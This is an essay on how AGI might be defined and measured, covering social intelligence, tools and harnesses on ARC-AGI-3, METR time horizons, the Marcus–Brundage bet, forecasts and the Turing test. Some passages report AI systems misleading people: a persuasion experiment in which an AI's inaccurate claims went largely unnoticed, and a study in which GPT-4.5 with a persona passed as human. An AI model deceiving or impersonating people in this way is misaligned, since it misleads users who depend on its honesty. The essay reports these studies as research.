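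Deception is a good reason to base a definition of AGI on abilities instead of tendencies. Burnell and colleagues include it in their list of social skills, so if an AGI had to tend to use every skill on the list, an honest system could not qualify. People would prefer a system that understands deception well enough to recognise it but does not deceive them. Ability is harder to test, because a system that refuses to lie gets the same score as one that can't. A tester could ask the system to detect other people's lies, but that is a somewhat different skill.

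The cooperative ability that matters most for generality is recognising what a shared task requires and doing it when asked. An uncooperative system could still be generally intelligent, just as an uncooperative person can be, but anyone deciding whether to put a system in charge of patients would care at least as much about whether it cooperates without being asked.

### Do people see social intelligence that isn't there?

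Many people already believe that AI systems have social intelligence. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 200 American adults. Of these, 89% said they had interacted with an AI agent they perceived as socially intelligent, and 63.5% agreed that current agents have social intelligence. Participants had first read a definition of the term, which may have influenced their answers.

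Their judgements depended mostly on how agents behave. People who thought that agents recognise emotions and respond well to them were especially likely to call agents socially intelligent (a correlation of 0.64). Believing that agents act on their own intentions was more weakly correlated with this judgement (0.37). Only two people said an AI agent could not be socially intelligent, arguing that this requires real feeling or understanding. Their objection is a process criterion, so better behaviour would not answer it.

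The survey measured what people believe, so it can't show whether they are mistaken. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt those beliefs. How much participants felt their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the professional canvassers, although it was instructed to persuade them with facts about the charity's impact.

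Still, people's impressions are better evidence about some parts of social intelligence than about others. Mathur and colleagues (2024) point out that social constructs depend on how people perceive them. If a user feels at ease with a chatbot, the chatbot has succeeded at part of social interaction, whatever is happening inside it. But the user's comfort is poor evidence that the chatbot can predict what a third person will do, because the prediction is right or wrong regardless of how anybody feels. Of the people who had met an agent they considered socially intelligent, 97% were thinking of a chatbot, and a private conversation with a polite chatbot gives little indication of how it would deal with a group or with someone whose interests conflict with its user's.

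## Does intelligence that depends on tools count?

Someone who is bad at arithmetic can get nearly every sum right with a calculator, but some of that accuracy comes from the calculator. AI systems raise the same problem on a larger scale, because companies now sell them with search engines, stored notes and the ability to run code they write. A system's score with tools depends both on how well it uses them and on what the tools can do.

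### Skill with a tool and help from a tool

Burnell and colleagues class tool use as a kind of action, alongside moving a robot's arm or a mouse pointer. They separate carrying out an action from choosing one, which depends on reasoning and planning. A system could therefore write well-formed search queries about the wrong things, or correctly choose to use a spreadsheet but be unable to operate it.

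The tool's own contribution is a separate matter. Suppose that three invented systems take a history test of 100 questions, first from memory and then with web search:

| System | Correct from memory | Correct with web search |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 95 |
| B | 40 | 95 |
| C | 85 | 80 |

Taken from memory, the test measures how much history a system has learned and can recall. Taken with search, it mostly measures whether the system identifies gaps in its knowledge, writes a useful query, picks a reliable page and reads it correctly. A and B perform equally well with search, though B has learned far less history. C has learned as much as A but does worse with search than without it, perhaps because it relies on the first page it finds.

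The gain from search doesn't measure search skill either. B gained 55 points and A only 10, but B had many more questions left to look up, and probably easier ones. To measure search skill alone, a tester could ask about events more recent than any of the systems' training data.

Hendrycks and colleagues set the rules on tools test by test. They switch tools off for common sense, arithmetic, memory and false answers, but allow search for current affairs, such as whether the American economy has been in recession for the past year. They give no rule for history, so two graders could ask the same system about the Congress of Vienna, one allowing search and the other not, and measure different abilities under the same heading.

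### Should testers remove the tools?

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, and give people the same tools. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness. Their reasons are partly practical, but they also point out that the human brain consists of different, connected systems, so there is no reason to test a machine's parts separately just because it has them.

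Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but can make it less informative. If everyone has a calculator, an arithmetic test reveals little about anyone. The same tools also don't help everyone equally. A code interpreter, which runs programs on request, is useless to somebody who can't program, so scores on a test that allows one would partly reflect programming ability, even if the test was meant to measure something else.

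Hendrycks and colleagues are more worried about giving a system credit for an ability it lacks. One example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. They argue that this hides the model's inability to recall reliably what it learned in training and its lack of a memory that changes with experience. A web search won't find what a client said on Tuesday, for instance. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval can also search private documents, but they don't think fetching facts from a database can replace the memory that learning requires. They warn that people who mistake such workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

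This argument depends on the prediction that the workarounds will fail outside the conditions in which they seem to succeed. There is good evidence that workarounds for memory do fail this way. In Li and colleagues' experiment on preferences, retrieval was hardly better than having no memory. But a plain file of notes did somewhat better, so the failure of one tool doesn't show that every tool will fail. If a store of notes someday did everything a memory does in every situation, it would be hard to identify a weakness that it masked.

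### Otto's notebook

Krakauer takes nearly the opposite view. He compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring the intelligence of a literate person who is forbidden to write. He argues that human brains have not changed substantially since the Palaeolithic, yet most of what makes people cognitively distinctive, including writing, mathematics and science, came later. People developed these abilities by building tools and institutions that took over work from the brain. He concludes that intelligence belongs to the person and their tools together, and that tests without tools will lose their meaning as tools become standard in AI.

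The history is a good reason to test systems with tools, but tests without tools are still meaningful. The history explains why people today can do more than their distant ancestors, but not why two people with the same laptop and library perform so differently. A doctor who suspects dementia also has a good reason to test what a patient can remember without a notebook. Krakauer thinks that a pure factor of general intelligence stops being well defined once tools are involved, but a researcher could give every system the same tools and look for a common factor in the results.

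Krakauer cites the philosopher Andy Clark, who gave the best-known argument for this view with David Chalmers in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Clark and Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. Their principle is that anything outside the head that does a job we would call cognitive inside the head is part of the cognitive process.

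Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically, so not every book would qualify as part of its reader's mind. They also considered requiring that he had consciously accepted the information earlier. A system that forgets everything overnight, but reads notes from an engineer-supplied notebook every morning and relies on them, is in Otto's position, and Clark and Chalmers would have good reason to count the notes as its memory. Web search is a weaker candidate, because a careful system checks what it finds rather than trusting it automatically.

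The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa make the main objection, which is that an object doesn't become part of a mind just by being causally connected to it. A mathematician may need a pencil to solve a problem, but the pencil isn't thinking. They call the mistake of treating such a connection as enough the coupling-constitution fallacy. They also argue that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas the marks in Otto's notebook mean something only because people have agreed how to read them. Clark has replied that the argument rests on the notebook's role in guiding what Otto does, not just on its connection to him.

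A definition of AGI based on abilities doesn't have to settle whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind, since he reaches the museum either way. The answer does affect what one can say about the parts, because if the notebook is only a tool, a model with a notebook might be an AGI even though the model alone is not. Clark and Chalmers's conditions are useful whoever is right, because an ability that depends on a notebook is only as reliable as access to the notebook.

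### One model, two scores

A harness can greatly change a system's score. ARC Prize recently measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The scores depend on how many actions the system needs compared with people.

In the standard harness, Astra decided which notes to carry forward as it played. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarised the conversation when it grew too long (compaction). The model, games and available moves were the same in both. Astra could not run code or search the web in either harness, because ARC Prize keeps such tools off during testing unless it declares otherwise. The harnesses therefore differed in how the system kept track of its own work, which is closer to using Otto's notebook than to using a calculator.

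The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. These are the results for all six settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter at the lowest setting than in the standard harness at the highest. The adapter also reduced the cost of the run at maximum effort from $26,000 to about $17,000.

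OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a likely explanation, based on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and runs them that way in its products, so the official harness tested the model under unfamiliar conditions.

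Astra needed both the better model and the better harness to score 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. According to OpenAI, the settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games with much the same settings.

The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, encourages the opposite mistake. It lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which comes from the official harness, and mentions Astra's different settings only in a footnote. Of the 92 points between those scores, about 55 separate the two models in the official harness, and the other 37 came with the adapter. (This split depends on changing the model first. Changing the harness first could give a different one, because a better model may make better use of its memory.)

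ARC Prize's standard harness score compares models from different companies using the same minimal interface. Its adapter score measures how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to buy the model.

A third question is how Astra compares with people, and neither harness matches the conditions of the human testers exactly:

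| Player | What it kept from earlier moves | Could it run code? |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | Their own memory, with no scratch pad | No |
| Astra, standard harness | Notes it chose to keep | No |
| Astra, Provider Adapter | Its private reasoning, with long conversations summarised | No |

The adapter seems closer to the human conditions, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. That is a reasonable test of whether a model knows what to write down, but it requires something the human testers never had to do. Most people would also struggle if they lost their train of thought after every move. The adapter's drawback is that ARC Prize can't see the reasoning it preserves, so outsiders can't check what the model is relying on.

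### When the system can write programs

Researchers at Duke University built a harness for ARC-AGI-3 that gives a model a coding tool. The model plays by writing and running Python code, as ARC Prize (2026) describes a similar entry in its competition. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness on both a known game and an unfamiliar one. With the harness, it scored 97.1% on the known game but still 0% on the unfamiliar one.

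The harness made nearly all the difference in one game and none in the other. This supports ARC Prize's decision to exclude custom harnesses from its official leaderboard, on the grounds that scores achieved with them partly measure the intelligence of the people who built them. But two games are a small sample, and a less specialised harness may transfer better. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its general-purpose harness, compared with 30.16% officially. If both figures are for the same games, a harness can help across a range of unfamiliar tasks.

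Astra went further and built its own tools. ARC Prize also ran it in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it execute code. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Astra was given the means to run code but not a maze solver, so its success is much better evidence of general ability than success with an engineer's solver would be. ARC Prize nevertheless attributes the results to the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no code interpreter.

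The scoring system makes such tools especially valuable. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) counts only actions that affect the game, not tool calls or reasoning steps. A system that writes a simulation of the game can try thousands of moves there, then play the best sequence and score as well as someone who saw the answer at once. The score measures how much experience of the game a player needs and, by design, excludes the computation behind each move. People can also think before they act, but they can't test thousands of positions in their heads.

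### What a definition has to specify

A definition of AGI should specify which tools the system has, and those tools should be available wherever the claim is supposed to hold. A medical system that relies on web search may do very well in a test and much worse in a hospital that forbids it to send patients' details over the internet. In such a case, a tester can easily check for the hidden weaknesses that worry Hendrycks and colleagues by removing the tool and seeing what the system can still do. For a fair comparison, people should lose their tools too, since an accountant also gets much less done without a spreadsheet.

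Who supplies the tools also matters. Noqta reports that François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI, would prohibit harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general-purpose settings that are open to every developer who uses the model. This rule is sensible for a definition too, but it leaves a difficult case. A company could sell every customer the same system with a thousand specialised tools, each built by people for one kind of job. To find out whether that system was general or just well equipped, a tester would need to give it a job that none of the tools fitted.

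All the evidence should also come from one system. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) warns against crediting Astra with the achievements of other models, such as a mathematical proof that a more capable internal OpenAI model produced and Astra then checked. Likewise, if a model passes one test in a programming harness and another in a research harness, no single system has passed both.

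A definition of AGI should specify what the people in the comparison may use, because "no tools" is ambiguous. Hendrycks and colleagues test arithmetic without tools, and one of their sample questions is to divide 15,267 by 721. Few adults could do that in their heads, but many could do it on paper. A language model that reasons in writing can set out the long division line by line before it answers, so it has the equivalent of paper even without tools.

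## Can milestones define AGI, and how far does the choice move forecasts?

Someone who defines AGI by an achievement, such as a large profit or a finished program, doesn't need to settle whether a system may use tools like a notebook or a search engine. An achievement also gives forecasters an event to put a date on, but the date depends heavily on which achievement they choose. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers put one version of human-level AI at 2047 and another, which sounds almost the same, at 2116.

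### Economic milestones

OpenAI's charter requires an AGI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and "most" could refer to jobs, hours or pay. Suppose an economy has 60 cleaners earning $20,000 a year and 40 engineers earning $100,000. A system that outperforms every engineer but cannot clean beats humans at 77% of the work measured by pay, and 40% measured by jobs. Todd reads the charter more strictly than either, to mean that one would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job.

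This vagueness mattered because, under Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced how the two companies tried to make this clause workable. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under an agreement from the previous year, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

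Accountants can check a profit, but it is poor evidence of generality. A system that only designed drugs might earn $100 billion if it found the right ones, while a system as capable as any human might never earn that much if three rivals sold something equally good and competed on price. The reported wording also referred to the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI might have been able to claim AGI based on projected profits.

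In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whatever the panel decided, but if the panel confirmed AGI, revenue sharing would end and Microsoft could lose access to research methods early. In April 2026 the companies also stopped tying revenue sharing to AGI. OpenAI agreed to pay Microsoft a share through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). It gave greater predictability as a reason for the new terms. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

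Narrower economic milestones are easier to apply. Todd suggests one for the automation of AI research, which a company reaches when losing its AI would slow its progress more than losing all its human researchers. No company would test this, but its managers could make an informed guess. A system could reach this milestone and still be useless in a hospital, so Todd offers it as something more precise to discuss than AGI, not as a definition of it.

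### Ten tasks and a bet

In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage staked $20,000 that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus staked $2,000 that it wouldn't. Both men will donate their stakes whatever happens, to charities the winner chooses. They agreed that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on robotics.

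| Human level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The best humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

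A system that could do everything in the first two rows would score six and fail. To reach eight, it would need at least two tasks from the last row, which hardly any human could manage. In that respect the standard is far above human level. But a system could also miss two of the tasks that ordinary adults can do and still pass. It might, for example, be unable to follow either a film or a novel. (Some combinations are unlikely to occur in practice, since it is hard to see how anything could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay without being able to follow a film.)

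In January 2025, soon after the bet, 54 forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus answered *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* and gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. That forecast is now almost two years old and predates most of the models in the sections above.

### How long would it take a person?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed grading systems by time in 2023. In his scheme, a system is a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI can recognise objects and tell whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI can do exams and diagnose patients, a one-day AGI can negotiate business deals, and a one-month AGI can carry out medium-term plans such as founding a startup. A one-year AGI would beat the experts at basically everything, because people can nearly always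 divide a longer project into parts that don't require a grasp of the whole.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures something narrower. Its researchers time human experts on software tasks, record which tasks a model completes, and fit a curve to the results. A simple version of the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β]

where *p* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is the length of task at which the predicted chance of success is 80%.

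Suppose *h* is 40 hours and β is 1. The model then succeeds at half of 40-hour tasks, 80% of ten-hour tasks, 90% of tasks that take about four and a half hours, and 99% of tasks that take 24 minutes. So a model with a horizon of a full working week could still fail at one in ten tasks that take a person a morning. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, which people often confuse with how long the model runs.

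*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes about 5.6 doublings, which over the 20 months between the 2025 paper and Faisal's report also comes to 3.6 months per doubling.

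This doesn't make Astra a one-week AGI in Ngo's sense. Ngo requires a system to beat experts at most cognitive tasks, whereas a 50% horizon requires it to complete half of a set of tasks of that length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the original tasks all involved software engineering or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between kinds of task.

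The November update included some work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests for AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR nevertheless rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Developers can train a model on millions of programs that a computer checks automatically, but nobody can automatically check whether a research direction was a good choice.

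Even within software, a task's difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This makes it risky to assume that the next few doublings of the time horizon will each be as easy as the last.

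The human experts' timings are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be 17 hours or 92. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date when a model reaches a given horizon by only about four months. That is tolerable in a forecast, but the same error could make a company's claim to have reached a milestone today false.

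### Public tests and moving targets

Marcus and Brundage disagree widely about the pace of AI, but they agreed on a test. Its tasks, deadline and stakes are public, so neither can easily claim later to have meant something else, which is the main attraction of a milestone.

Milestones also show forecasters when they are wrong. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five hours at the time. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. A forecast of when "human-level intelligence" will arrive would be much harder to prove wrong within seven weeks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*,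 a report from the research organisation RAND, one of the field's main weaknesses is that it has too few forecasts that events have already settled, and without them nobody can tell whose forecasts to trust.

However, a system can often reach a milestone by narrower means than the milestone's author expected. In the nineteenth century William Shanks spent many years calculating π to 707 decimal places. A cheap laptop can do it in a fraction of a second, so if time horizons are measured by how long a task takes a person, the laptop has a horizon of years at this one task. Commenters on Marcus and Brundage's post raised similar worries. One thought that a specialised program like AlphaFold might make the Nobel-calibre discovery. Another noted that a single legal brief with no invented cases could be a fluke. A third expected companies to game any test they were racing to pass.

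People also replace milestones after systems pass them. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By March the new set was nearly too easy as well. Opus 4.6 failed so few tasks that the 95% confidence interval around its 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update therefore added even longer tasks.

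For METR, this extends the range it can measure. The unit is still an hour of human work, so the old and new results remain roughly comparable. Replacing a definition of AGI is more serious. If a system passes a milestone and everyone then agrees that it isn't an AGI, the milestone can't have been what they meant by the term. They may have changed their minds for a good reason, having learned that a narrow system can do the task. But this is also a reason to doubt the next milestone, at least until somebody shows that a narrow system can't pass it.

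### Forecasts of different events

Recent predictions of AGI range from a few months away to the next century, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. Anthropic predicts what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains that such a system would be more skilled than the most capable humans and able to work alone for weeks, and that its developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

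Shane Legg sets a much lower standard with "minimal AGI", a system that can do the mental tasks we would expect a typical person to be able to do. Digg reported in November 2026 that Legg put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at 65%, an estimate he called provisional.

Adam Khoja forecast when a company would publicly release a model that scores above 95% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure of abilities, a question he posed with Hiscott. He went through the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points and judged how hard each would be to fix. On one set of spatial puzzles, for example, models had improved from 43.8% to 70.8% in 15 months, against a human average of 88.9%, so he expected ordinary engineering to fix that weakness. He has since written that newer models make him more confident in the forecast.

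The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports the views of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

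The last two rows of the table come from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* described it as the most recent large survey of experts.

| Definition | Who gave the forecast | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Powerful AI", better than the most capable humans | Anthropic | Early 2027 | Expected |
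| Minimal AGI, able to do what people typically can | Shane Legg, November 2026 | Before 2028 | 65% |
| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | 54 forecasters on Metaculus, January 2025 | End of 2027 | 17% |
| AI that can automate AI research | Todd, 2026 | Before 2029 | About 25% |
| Score of 95% or more on ten abilities | Adam Khoja, October 2025 | End of 2028 | 50% |
| The same | Adam Khoja, October 2025 | End of 2030 | 80% |
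| Better than top professionals in every non-physical occupation | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047 | 50%, if it happens before 2100 |
| The same | AI experts, spring 2026 | 2050 | 50%, if it happens before 2100 |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 | 50% |
| Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 | 50% |

Khoja gives 80% by 2030, while the experts in the 2026 panel give only 25% by 2039, even assuming that AGI will arrive this century. Both forecasts can be reasonable, because a model could match a well-educated adult on ten abilities without outperforming nine out of ten tax lawyers, air traffic controllers and film editors at their own jobs. Requiring this in every occupation makes the standard harder to meet. If there were 200 such occupations and AI had an independent 99% chance of reaching the standard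 in each, it would have only a 13% chance of reaching it in all of them. Occupations aren't independent, so the true figure would be higher, but a few occupations where AI falls short could still delay this kind of AGI for years.

The price limit has a similar effect. A system that can do all the work but costs 20 times as much as people do isn't an AGI under this definition. It would become one if its price fell by three-quarters, even if its abilities didn't change. But the definition fixes human performance at its 2025 level, so professionals who get better with the help of AI won't raise the standard.

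The experts' 2050 also depends on a condition. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist by 2100, and more precisely that a majority of the panel would agree that it did. The median year of 2050 applies only if that happens. Without the condition, the chance by 2050 is about 80% × 50% = 40%, and the date by which AGI is as likely as not moves to around 2057. (This is approximate, since it combines the medians of many people's answers and assumes a steady rise between the dates they gave.)

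The surveys that gave 2047 and 2050 asked different people about different events, so the later date in the second survey doesn't show that experts have become more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel twice, nine months apart, how much AI would have changed society by 2040. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

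### Why is full automation 69 years later?

Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when this would be true of every *occupation*, a milestone they called full automation of labour. The medians were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

This is odd, because an occupation seems to be made up of tasks. Once machines can do every task a plumber does, they can do the plumber's job. On that reading, full automation should come no later than the point when machines can do every task, and possibly earlier, because some tasks, such as playing chess for fun, aren't part of anyone's occupation.

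*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the difference to economic deployment, which full automation supposedly requires in addition to capability. That explanation would fit a question about when machines will actually replace workers, but Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some respondents may have thought about slow employers and cautious regulators despite this instruction.

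The order of the questions probably matters more. The researchers who forecast full automation had first considered several particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Someone who has just thought about surgeons will notice obstacles that "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Each researcher answered only one version, so nobody had to reconcile the two dates.

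In the year since the previous survey, the median date for every task had also come forward by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for every occupation by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. A median that can move that far in one year isn't a precise estimate. It mostly shows that the respondents thought full automation was very far off, and that they became somewhat less sure of this after ChatGPT appeared.

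Definitions therefore explain part of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive, but how researchers frame the question also matters. In the 2023 survey, changing the framing moved the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stayed the same. Forecasts also depend on who is asked, even when the milestone is precise. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would have an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median superforecaster gave 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

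All three forecasts may be far too late. During the survey, METR measured an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the best model would reach eight hours by October 2026. If it doubled every seven months, the rate METR originally found for the years since 2019, the best model would reach eight hours in early 2027. A forecaster who expects this milestone in 2030 either thinks the trend is about to slow sharply or has not extrapolated it.

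### How a clause can decide the answer

Forecasting sites try to prevent disputes by specifying exactly what would settle each question, so an answer can depend on a requirement that few people have in mind when they talk about AGI. For example, some of Metaculus's AGI questions include robotics thresholds. A system that equalled every lawyer and scientist would not meet those criteria if it couldn't also control a robot.

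The Metaculus question on Marcus and Brundage's bet is still open, and the terms of the bet leave a lot to interpretation. In one hypothetical but plausible scenario for the end of 2027, a general-purpose system can do seven of the ten tasks, but not the books, the screenplays or the scientific discoveries. A second system, which a company built for chemistry, has made a discovery that many chemists think deserves a Nobel Prize.

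Whether Brundage has won depends first on how many systems may share the work. The terms rule out "10 completely separate systems" but allow some tailoring to each task, at a reasonable cost. A judge who reads them literally could count the discovery as the eighth task, because two systems are far fewer than ten. But the bet was meant to test for generality, and a judge who cares about that purpose might refuse to count a program that can do only chemistry. Marcus used a stricter standard in another forecast, recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, that no "single system" would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. If the bet had also required a single system, the chemistry program would clearly not count.

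The discovery must also be made with "little or no human involvement". If chemists chose the problem and ran the experiments, the judges would have to decide how much help is too much. The discovery also has to be "paradigm-shifting", which people often can't tell until decades later. Nobel committees tend to wait a long time before awarding a prize.

The outcome of the proof task is also uncertain. The original task was to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. After the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to this setup, Marcus and Brundage limited the test to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, or that need only a little extra reading to connect to them. The system must succeed on all 20 papers, so Brundage could lose the bet over a single failed proof. A system with an independent 95% chance on each paper would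 pass only 36% of the time, and one with a 99% chance would pass 82% of the time. If the requirement were 18 out of 20, the first system would be very likely to pass.

Another clause helps Brundage by letting a task count even if nobody has built a system for it, provided that somebody could do so with modest resources. Marcus and Brundage wanted to know what is technically feasible, and they suggested about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. The judges might therefore credit AI with an Oscar-calibre screenplay that nobody has produced, if they believe a small team could have built a system to write one. That would give Brundage an eighth task even without the chemistry program.

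The two men could agree completely about what these systems can do and still disagree about who won the bet. They anticipated this, so they gave the judges broad discretion and as many months as they need. Anyone who assigns a probability to the outcome is therefore predicting both how good AI will be and how a few judges will interpret the terms.

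## Should AGI be judged by how a system behaves?

The judges of Marcus and Brundage's bet will have to interpret a list of tasks the two men wrote in advance. Alan Turing's imitation game, proposed in 1950, has no such list. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, each trying to seem human, and can ask about anything. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which. Turing thought questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". Because the judge makes up the questions along the way, the game is a behavioural criterion, unlike an exam.

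### Passing for a person

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each round, one participant acted as the judge and had five minutes to chat on a split screen with another participant and an AI system. The AI system's replies arrived after a delay that imitated reading and typing. The judge then had to say which of the two was human.

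Two language models, GPT-4.5 and Llama-3.1-405B, played both with and without a persona. The persona was a set of instructions to write like an introverted 19-year-old who uses some slang and usually types fewer than five words. An older model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as comparisons. These are the results from 1,023 games:

| System | How often judges took it for the human |
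|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person, which is more than the game requires. Turing had predicted that by about the year 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that standard even without the persona, since judges chose correctly in only 64% of those games, but ELIZA and GPT-4o did not.

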